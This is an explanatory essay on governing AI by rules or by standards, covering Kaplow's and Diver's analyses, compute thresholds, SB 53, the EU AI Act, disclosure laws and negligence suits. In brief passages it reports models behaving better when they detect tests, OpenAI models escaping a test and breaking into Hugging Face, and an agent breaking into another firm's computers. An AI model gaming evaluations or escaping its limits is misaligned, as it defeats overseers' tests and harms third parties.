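# Governing AI by standards judged after the fact

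## Rules, standards and the cost of each

Governments that want companies to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) safely can write the law in two ways. They can specify beforehand what a company must do, such as which tests it must run on a new system and what result the system must reach before release. Or they can impose a broad duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and leave a court or regulator to decide after the event whether the company met it. Lawmakers have faced this choice over road traffic, toxic waste, air safety and banking, and lawyers and economists have argued about it for decades. One reason to prefer a broad duty for AI is that nobody, including the developers, can write down in full how a general-purpose system should behave in every situation it may meet. But judging conduct afterwards costs money too, and companies can't be sure what the duty requires until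 a court or regulator decides.

A *rule* is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts. Under a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, for example, a driver who does 36 has broken the rule whether the road was empty or crowded, and the police can show this with a speed reading alone. A *standard* is a legal command whose content a court or regulator settles case by case, after people have acted. To apply the standard "drive reasonably", a court has to consider the traffic, the weather, the state of the brakes and anything else that seems relevant, then decide what a reasonable driver would have done. In *adjudication*, a court, regulator or ombudsman (an official who settles complaints against firms or public bodies) decides whether past conduct met a rule or standard. A *principle* is a broadly worded duty in a regulator's rulebook, such as "treat customers fairly". It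 works as a standard because a firm learns for certain what fairness required only when someone applies the words to what the firm has already done.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a principle and a matching rule for AI. The principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", where frontier systems are general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. The rule is that developers must test such systems for dangerous capabilities by following a particular written protocol. An inspector who enforces the protocol checks whether the developer followed it, and a developer that did has complied even if the tests missed something. An adjudicator who applies the principle has a much larger job, because they must work out what "safe" meant for that kind of system at that date, given what the developer could have known.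 The developer had to guess the answer to the same question before release.

### How detailed a law is, and when it gets its content

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards only by when someone decides which kinds of conduct the law treats differently. For a rule, the lawmaker decides this in advance, when issuing the command, while for a standard it is decided afterwards, in adjudication. How finely the law distinguishes between kinds of conduct is a separate question, although many writers assume that rules are crude and standards subtle.

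*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a later encyclopedia entry, illustrates the difference in timing with water pollution. A lawmaker might publish a list of hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or might simply forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide after a release which substances those are. Either version, like a rule or standard for driving, can be simple or elaborate. The list may have five entries or five thousand, and the court may glance at a label or hear a month of testimony from toxicologists.

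| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker settles the content in advance (rule) | 30 mph on every road | A schedule of limits by road, vehicle, weather and hour |
| Court settles the content afterwards (standard) | "Drive reasonably", where the court looks only at speed and traffic | "Drive reasonably", where engineers reconstruct the crash for the court |

Rules can draw finer distinctions than standards do in practice. People take standards to be subtler because a standard leaves an adjudicator free to consider every relevant fact, but Kaplow points out that adjudicators don't have the unlimited time and money this would take. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, the parties do not commission many expert studies and the judge does not weigh every possibility. Tax codes and many safety regulations, which are rules, draw far more distinctions than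 a jury would if asked how much tax a person should pay or how safe a machine should be. By the same reasoning, a long testing protocol that specialists spent a year writing could well draw finer distinctions about AI systems than a jury that hears about one system for two weeks.

The difference in timing is also a matter of degree. A lawmaker can publish a partial list, or name the criteria that a court must use. Kaplow adds that a law's wording is a poor guide to how closely it resembles a rule. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, companies are in almost the same position as if the legislature had enacted the study's findings. Similarly, a law that said only that AI systems must be "safe" would work much like a rule if every developer knew that courts would follow one published testing guide.

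The word "standard" can mislead because engineers use it for a published technical specification, which in legal terms is closer to a rule. Kaplow remarks that most dictionaries define "rule" and "standard" in terms of each other.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A law is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that the lawmaker had no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive when it permits conduct that the lawmaker meant to stop. A 30 mph speed limit is both, because it penalises a driver who does 35 on a straight, empty road at dawn and allows another to do 28 on an icy road past a school.

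In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver illustrated the problem with three versions of a law on when airline pilots must retire. The policymaker in his example wants a pilot to stop flying when the risk of an accident, multiplied by its consequences, exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The first version bars anyone from piloting a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements, and bars any pilot whose numbers fall in a disqualifying combination.

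Everybody understands the age limit, but it would ground many pilots who should keep flying and might let some fly who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" version is short and seems to match the policymaker's goal, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. Diver also notes that this match is an assumption, because it depends on readers taking "unreasonable" to mean economically inefficient. The tables may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they are laborious to use.

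Diver names three competing qualities of laws. A law is transparent if its words have a plain and shared meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted. He sketches an experiment to measure them, in which researchers would ask a sample of the people subject to a law to decide hypothetical cases. Agreement among the respondents would measure transparency, their response time would measure accessibility, and their agreement with the lawmaker's answers would measure congruence. Diver concedes that these measures would be expensive and would only approximate the qualities themselves.

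Fixing one fault tends to bring back another. Suppose the lawmaker keeps the age limit but exempts robust sixty-year-olds. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague again, and one for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes has little to do with flying. The lawmaker could instead keep "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors to consider, such as age, alertness and skill. Diver thinks such lists add little clarity unless the lawmaker also says what the factors mean and how much weight each one gets.

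A compute threshold, like an age limit, triggers a legal rule at a fixed number, in this case an amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetical steps. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶. As Schuett and colleagues observe, computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the risk it poses. The law can therefore cover a harmless model trained with a lot of computation and miss a dangerous one trained efficiently. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones, so a cautious government will set it lower than a permissive one.

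Lawmakers have nonetheless had a good reason to choose computation. A developer can plan how much to use, and so knows before training whether the law applies. Capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a developer could not know beforehand what a law triggered by capability would require. Schuett and colleagues describe the threshold as a first filter: developers above it must carry out extensive risk assessments, and the results determine whether further duties apply.

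Kaplow argues that over-inclusion and under-inclusion, usually blamed on rules, come mainly from a lack of detail, which can be supplied before or after people act. Diver's tables supply it in advance. A court that applies "reasonable" carelessly will misjudge cases, as happens under an age limit, with the added drawback that nobody could have predicted the mistake.

### Counting the costs

A regulator must commission studies and choose a safe threshold for each substance before it can publish a list of hazardous ones. It can forbid "hazardous" releases without doing either at first, but then every company that handles chemicals must run its own studies or pay lawyers to predict what a court would conclude. If a case comes to court, the judge must make the inquiry that the regulator skipped. When there is a published list, companies and judges can look up the substance instead.

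Kaplow builds the economic comparison on this pattern. A rule usually costs more to create. A standard usually costs more each time someone seeks advice about a planned action, and more again each time an adjudicator applies it to a past one. The rule is the cheaper of the two once the extra advice and judging costs exceed the extra cost of writing it. In symbols, a rule is cheaper when

*T* × (*n* × *a* + *m* × *j*) > *F*

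where *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *n* is the number of firms that need advice, *a* is what each of them saves on advice in a year because the rule is clear, *m* is the number of cases a year, *j* is the saving on each case, and *T* is the number of years before the rule goes out of date.

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice between a rule and a standard depends on each quantity. Suppose that a detailed rule on testing AI models would cost $20 million more to write than a one-line duty of care. Under the rule, five developers would each save $50,000 a year on legal advice, or $250,000 together, and four cases a year would each cost $2 million less to judge, saving $8 million. The rule would therefore save $8.25 million a year and pay for itself in about 2.4 years. If changes in the technology made the rule useless after one year, the government and the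 firms would together have spent $20 million to save $8.25 million, and the standard would have been cheaper.

Now suppose the rule governs deployers, the businesses that use AI models in their own products and services. If 100,000 deployers each save only $1,000 a year, their savings on advice alone come to $100 million a year, enough to cover the cost of the rule within three months.

| Firms that must comply | Cases a year | Yearly saving from a rule | Time to recover $20 million |
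|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, saving $50,000 each | 4 | $8.25 million | about 2.4 years |
| 5 developers, saving $50,000 each | 1 | $2.25 million | about 8.9 years |
| 5 developers, saving $50,000 each | none | $0.25 million | 80 years |
| 100,000 deployers, saving $1,000 each | none | $100 million | about 2.4 months |

With so few developers, nearly all of the saving comes from cheaper trials. The case for or against a detailed rule for a handful of companies therefore depends on how often they will end up in court and what a trial costs. Litigation hardly affects the result when a rule binds a hundred thousand businesses.

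Kaplow also argues that people who can find out cheaply what the law requires are more likely to do it. Under a clear rule, fewer firms abandon harmless projects out of fear, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones in the mistaken belief that no court would object. This can hold even where a court would tailor a standard closely to each case, since the tailoring affects conduct only as far as firms can foresee it. If clearer guidance in the example also prevented $12 million of harm a year among the five developers, the yearly benefit would rise to $20.25 million. The rule would then recover its cost in just under a year, even if it became worthless soon after. But a rule that directs developers to the wrong tests will add harm each year that it stays in force, and that harm has to be subtracted from the benefit.

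Firms do not always buy the legal advice that an unclear law calls for. Discussing detailed laws that are costly to understand, Kaplow reasons that people with little to gain from an activity will tend to drop it without asking a lawyer, and people with a great deal to gain will tend to go ahead without asking. Those in between pay for advice because the answer would change their decision. Low spending on compliance is therefore weak evidence that a law is easy to follow, since it may mean that hardly anyone has tried. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release is likely to be among those who go ahead without asking.

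Kaplow's comparison became a common starting point for later work, and Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, relied heavily on it to set out the economics of the subject. The comparison is hard to apply to an actual statute because the legislature would have to know, before passing the law, how many firms will need advice, how many disputes will reach a court, what each will cost and how long a rule would last. For AI, predicting how long a rule would last is close to guesswork. The comparison also assumes that all sides know the costs of compliance, but a firm that alone knows what its precautions cost can act strategically to influence where a court or regulator eventually sets the standard.

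### What a first ruling changes

In most legal systems, a standard becomes less vague over time because courts and regulators look to their past decisions. Kaplow describes precedent, a decision that governs later cases, as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only in part. The worked example left out this effect by assuming that a standard stays equally vague.

Suppose a court holds that a developer failed to take reasonable care because it released a model without testing whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The next developer's lawyers no longer have to predict how a court would treat the lack of such a test, and on that point the next judge only has to ask whether the developer ran one. The ruling leaves open how thorough the test must be and what the developer must do about a worrying result. Passing remarks in judicial opinions and public statements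 by enforcement agencies have a similar but milder effect, because they guide firms without binding anyone.

This weakens the case for writing a rule at the start. If the first year's rulings settle half of what was in dispute among the five developers, a rule would save $8.25 million in that year but only about $4.1 million in each year after it, and recovering the $20 million would take nearly four years instead of 2.4. How much care the first court takes also matters. Kaplow notes that a long and costly inquiry makes little sense when the answer will affect one case, but much more sense when it will set a precedent. On this view, an expensive first trial about AI testing might be worth the money if it settles questions that would otherwise be argued again in a hundred later disputes.

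Kaplow is nevertheless sceptical of waiting for precedents. Someone has to formulate the law eventually, and until a court rules, everyone goes without guidance. The main benefit of delay is information, but many courts set precedents knowing little more than the legislature could have known at the outset. A lawsuit also provides facts only about whichever accident happened to reach court, whereas a commissioned study could have examined the whole field. This argument is strong where the facts already exist and only need collecting, as with the toxicity of a known solvent. It is much weaker where the facts do not exist yet, because no study commissioned today can establish what next year's models will do when millions of people use them.

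A precedent can also lose its value. Kaplow cites earlier economic work that likens a body of precedent to a stock of capital that depreciates. A ruling on how to test a system that answers questions may be of little help with one that spends days carrying out tasks by itself, and a court facing the newer system will have to redo much of the work.

### When a standard is the better choice

Standards cost less than rules when the conduct is rare. Kaplow's examples come from waste disposal. Thousands of small dry cleaners and garages dispose of the same fluids in the same few ways, and none could easily work out the environmental effects alone, so a regulator should study the matter once and publish the permitted methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, detailed rules would cover situations that may never arise, so the regulator does better to impose a general duty and investigate if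 something goes wrong.

The relevant frequency is how often people engage in the conduct, and the number of lawsuits can be a bad measure of that. A field may produce few cases because a clear rule keeps many people out of trouble, because harm is unlikely or hard to detect, or because the parties settle. Another may produce many cases, each about a situation so peculiar that nobody would have thought to write a rule for it. Much negligence litigation is like this, which shows why variety also favours standards. If no two situations are alike, a rule written for one is no use in the next, and any single rule could govern only a few situations, however busy the field is.

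*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Kaplow's analysis to rapid technological change. In its account, clarity in advance is the greatest strength of rules, but it becomes a liability when circumstances change quickly, because the cost of making rules hinders adaptation. One of the example rules in Schuett and colleagues would require developers to train their models further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. A developer that found a safer method would have to keep using the old one or break the law.

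Kaplow disputes that change always favours standards. Lawmakers revise rules so often in tax and environmental law that these fields, which rely heavily on rules, hardly change more slowly than negligence law. Courts can adapt a standard without an amendment, but firms then also have to predict how it will change, which makes their advice more expensive. Whether change favours standards therefore depends on how much it costs to revise a rule. In the example of the five developers, suppose that the rule needs an update at the start of every year after the first. If each update costs $4 million, the rule still becomes cheaper overall by the end of its fourth year. If each costs more than $8.25 million, the yearly savings never make up for the rule's extra costs, and the standard stays cheaper.

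These conditions point to different answers for different kinds of AI. A handful of companies train frontier models, each new model differs from the last, and a testing method can be out of date within months. Software that reads medical scans, by contrast, performs one task over and over, and doctors can check its answers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says it is hard to determine what an open-ended test such as reasonable care would require of an AI system's decisions. It suggests that where people can measure human and machine performance objectively, as with scans, regulators could set minimum performance levels, probably starting at the human level and rising as the systems improve. A fixed score of that kind is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

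For frontier models, Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers interpret them, and move towards rules as knowledge grows. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They accept that anyone who rejects those assumptions may have reason to want more rules from the start.

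## Why AI behaviour is hard to specify, and what AI laws say instead

A legislature that wanted to govern a general-purpose AI model by precise rules would need to know what the model can do and which of its abilities are dangerous. Even the model's developers often learn this only after training it, because they train it on vast amounts of text and other data instead of programming its behaviour line by line, and then run tests to find out what it has learned. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that nobody can readily predict all the capabilities of the most advanced models before development, and that some may stay unknown for a while afterwards.

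AI behaviour is also hard to specify because the same answer can be useful or harmful depending on who asks for it. An explanation of a flaw in a web server helps both the engineer who has to repair it and the thief who wants to get in, and often nothing in the request shows which of them is asking. A rule that forbids such explanations would keep them from both. Lawmakers could add exceptions, but these would have the same problem as Diver's exemptions for healthy older pilots.

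Statutes with precise rules for advanced AI therefore tend to tie them to something easier to measure than behaviour, usually the amount of computation used in training.

### A threshold that dates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a compute threshold ten times the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ operations. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year.

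On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published figures that cast doubt on California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. SB 53 counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. Kaplan's total also includes those later stages, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

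Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 if even one of its models exceeds 10²⁶ operations. But some duties depend on the individual model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model above that threshold, but not when it releases one below it. The law can therefore require a report on a large, mediocre model and not on a smaller one that leads the field. A rival that built a leading model without ever exceeding the threshold would have no duties under the Act. The European threshold of 10²⁵ is less likely to miss leading models for now, since a model can exceed it with far less than 10²⁶ operations.

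If developers need *g* times less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, matching a model that took *C* operations to train will take *C* ÷ *gᵗ* operations after *t* years. The largest training runs also keep growing. The table uses invented rates, with efficiency tripling and the largest run quadrupling each year.

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today | Largest training run |
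|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

Whether "updating" a threshold means raising or lowering it depends on the legislature's aim. A legislature must lower the threshold each year to keep covering every model as capable as today's most capable ones, but raise it to bind only the few companies at the frontier. Under the first aim, even the European figure would be too high by the third year. After three years, the thresholds required by the two aims would be more than 1,700 times apart.

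Within a few months, drafts of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, first extended coverage beyond a computation threshold and then narrowed it. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. *Legal Considerations* explains that the second test was meant to catch capable models that needed little computation. The final version dropped that test and required that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have released large models from the law as computation became cheaper.

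People who worry about small companies want the threshold to rise. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that moved with the largest training run, and covered everything within a factor of ten of it, would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. The research group Epoch AI also concluded that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. These forecasts may run high, since Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too large. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵, which he said Anthropic had written. He predicted that the bill would "eventually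 sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). But raising the threshold to 10²⁶ to protect startups would also have exempted most of the models Anthropic released that year.

Another measure, pretraining loss, might stay useful longer than a compute threshold. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even when it uses no more computation, so the loss reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. It does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss figures in reply,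 calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

A rule that requires models to pass a specific test before release has a separate problem. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it detects them can pass without being safe in ordinary use.

### Who may change the number

Kaplow's answer to outdated rules was that lawmakers can revise them, so much depends on who can do so and how easily. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the threshold itself. *Legal Considerations* notes that the Act gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend it. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold poses systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider of a model above the threshold can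 argue that its model is an exception. The threshold therefore works as a presumption, and the underlying test is vaguer: whether the model has "high-impact capabilities".

California gave its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, later amendments removed that power and instead required the state's Department of Technology to send legislators recommendations every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027, which is four weeks after Kaplan published his figures. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature passes another statute.

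According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the statute also requires the department to consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two criteria favour a test based on computation over any test of what a model can do. The third favours computation less than it seems to, because outside estimates of Claude's training were far off. Legislators foresaw part of the problem, acknowledging in the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need more legislation.

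*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) agrees with Schuett and colleagues that a threshold should be only a first filter, and advises regulators to update it and add other measures as the technology changes. But nobody is obliged to look more closely at a leading model that falls below the threshold.

### What lawmakers can specify now

Some rules that lawmakers might want for AI companies avoid the trouble with compute thresholds. A deadline for reporting an accident doesn't depend on how a company trains its models, and an inspector can easily check whether the company met it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds such deadlines in many of them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death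 or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

Lawmakers could also write specific rules for security. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole model. A rule could require developers to encrypt the weights, have two people approve any transfer and log every access. Banks and cloud computing firms have long worked under such controls. Yet the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Both laws leave to later judgement what lawmakers could have partly settled in advance.

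These rules still require judgement in borderline cases. Under the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, the 72 hours could start when a developer learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. A company that spent a week deciding whether its agent had broken into another firm's computers or only used a password it found there might have to defend that delay in court. Lists of security controls go out of date as attackers improve, though a regulator would lose little by still requiring encryption after it had stopped being sufficient. Meeting a deadline or keeping an access log doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release, and the statutes use broader terms for that question.

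### What the laws leave to judgement

The table gives the main phrases and where each measure stood in late 2026.

| Measure | Words that need judgement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | In force; the Commission has had power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Whether systemic risks are "acceptable" | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |
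| California SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | "unreasonable risk of critical harm", in the 2025 bill only | Amended to resemble SB 53; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | "reasonable care" | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |
| California SB 1047 | "reasonable care"; "unreasonable risk" | Never law; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
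| UK's five principles | "robust, secure and safe" | Guidance for existing regulators, without a new statutory duty |

Of the laws now in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a broad safety duty on frontier developers. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate it with methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not fix how much risk may remain after mitigation. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, test their models against them, and hold back any model that fails. Most of the leading Western developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can point to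 the code to show that they comply with the Act. But each company writes its own criteria, so the Commission's AI Office may still have to decide whether those criteria were adequate.

SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't prescribe the tests or the results that should stop a release, but if a company breaks its published framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. In Kaplow's terms, the developer writes a rule for itself and the state enforces it. According to the official summary of the Act on LegiScan, a legislative database, large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. The Act forbids materially false or misleading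 statements about catastrophic risk, so someone must still judge what was misleading. But courts will have much less room to judge whether the precautions were adequate, because a company that promises little and keeps its promise has complied with the framework requirement.

SB 1047 would have gone much further. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators changed this to "reasonable care" after developers objected. Courts have applied "reasonable care" in negligence law for well over a century, and several lawsuits against AI companies are also based on negligence. CSIS notes that the bill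 also imposed duties on auditors and on firms that supply computing power.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the prohibition.

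Colorado's 2024 act addressed a different danger, unfair discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care to protect consumers from any known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of such discrimination. To make this standard less vague, the act listed certain tasks, such as impact assessments and notices to consumers. A company that carried them out would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the Attorney General could try to rebut that presumption. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, effective from January 2027, that relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and an opportunity for human review.

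The United Kingdom set out its five principles in a 2023 policy paper: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Under the first, AI systems should "function in a robust, secure and safe way". Regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and finance, interpret the principles within their own fields under their existing powers. A company faces no penalty for breaching a principle as such. Under the British measure, unlike the others, even who judges depends on which regulator has authority over the product.

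### From duties of care to duties of disclosure

Between 2024 and mid-2026, several US states moved away from broad standards of conduct for AI and towards disclosure rules. California's governor vetoed a duty of reasonable care, and the state enacted disclosure requirements a year later. New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk and adopted disclosure rules much like California's. Colorado repealed its duty of care before anyone had to comply with it, and Illinois later passed its own frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. On 17 November 2026, Moses wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that in California "nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must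 meet before release."

Supporters of these laws most often defend them by pointing to a lack of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and acting late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 aims to ease this dilemma by making companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose and publish their own precautions, while the state checks what they say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, cited the group's recommendations when he expanded SB 53 into a transparency law (press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The argument from lack of evidence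 has some force against a plain duty of care. Kaplow complained that a lawsuit yields facts only about the accident that reached court. A disclosure law collects facts from every covered developer, including those that have had no accident.

Bailey gives a related reason, that the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". This is a good argument against writing a testing protocol into a statute, but it doesn't explain why legislators gave up reasonable care, which courts can adapt to new technology without an amendment. Newsom's veto message doesn't explain that choice either. His main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could "give the public a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Both objections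 concern the bill's scope, and a wider duty of care would have answered them at least as well as a disclosure law that kept a compute threshold.

Cost and political pressure explain more of the change. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 act with reservations about its burden on business and asked legislators to revise it. Hochul presented the New York rewrite as a way to give companies a common benchmark in two large technology states. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and stripped out safety and liability provisions. The California Assembly's analysis partly supports this, since the amendments that met opponents' objections also dropped a requirement for independent audits. The published reasons about evidence may be sincere, but companies had an obvious interest in a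 duty they could satisfy by publishing a document.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a disclosure law it had opposed, after the company's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, two years after he had vetoed tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". The recommendations would also make independent testing compulsory throughout training and release, and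 let the state order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of this was law by early December 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January. Members of Congress had outlined federal bills of their own, but for the moment the federal government relied on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. The governor's summary leaves open whether the "baseline standards" would be rules, such as a list of required tests, or broad duties that someone applies later, although it would be possible to start with duties and add rules. Either way, independent testers would need to know what counts as a failure. California has already begun to build a profession of independent testers under SB 813,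 which lets the state approve private verification organisations. Moses notes that a developer's decision to undergo such an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability if someone later sues over harm, so a court could still find that a company with a clean audit had been careless.

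## How a court decides whether an AI company took reasonable care

When someone sues a company over accidental harm, the case usually falls under the law of *negligence*, which makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. To win, the injured person, or claimant, must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Proving each of these means showing that it is more likely than not.

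### Who owes a duty to whom

A judge usually decides whether a duty exists, often before any witness has testified. American law starts from a broad duty of reasonable care. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes it as a duty that everyone owes by default to everyone else. A company whose AI agents damage a stranger's computers would struggle to deny owing this duty. The law is less settled when a user does the harm with a chatbot's help, because American courts don't normally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, though they make exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take steps to protect that person.

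A claimant in a federal court in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

If a judge accepts that argument, the case ends without a ruling on what precautions a careful developer takes. A settlement can also end a case before such a ruling. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida allowed negligence claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage boy, but the parties later agreed to settle. In Kaplow's account of precedent, rulings gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, but that requires cases to continue until a court rules on precautions.

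A company can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system would do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and colleagues, explains that AI agents make this argument more plausible. The user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and may recruit other agents, so it can act in ways that neither the user nor the developer expected. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the resulting "responsibility gap" in criminal law, where harm occurs but nobody had enough control over the system to be blamed.

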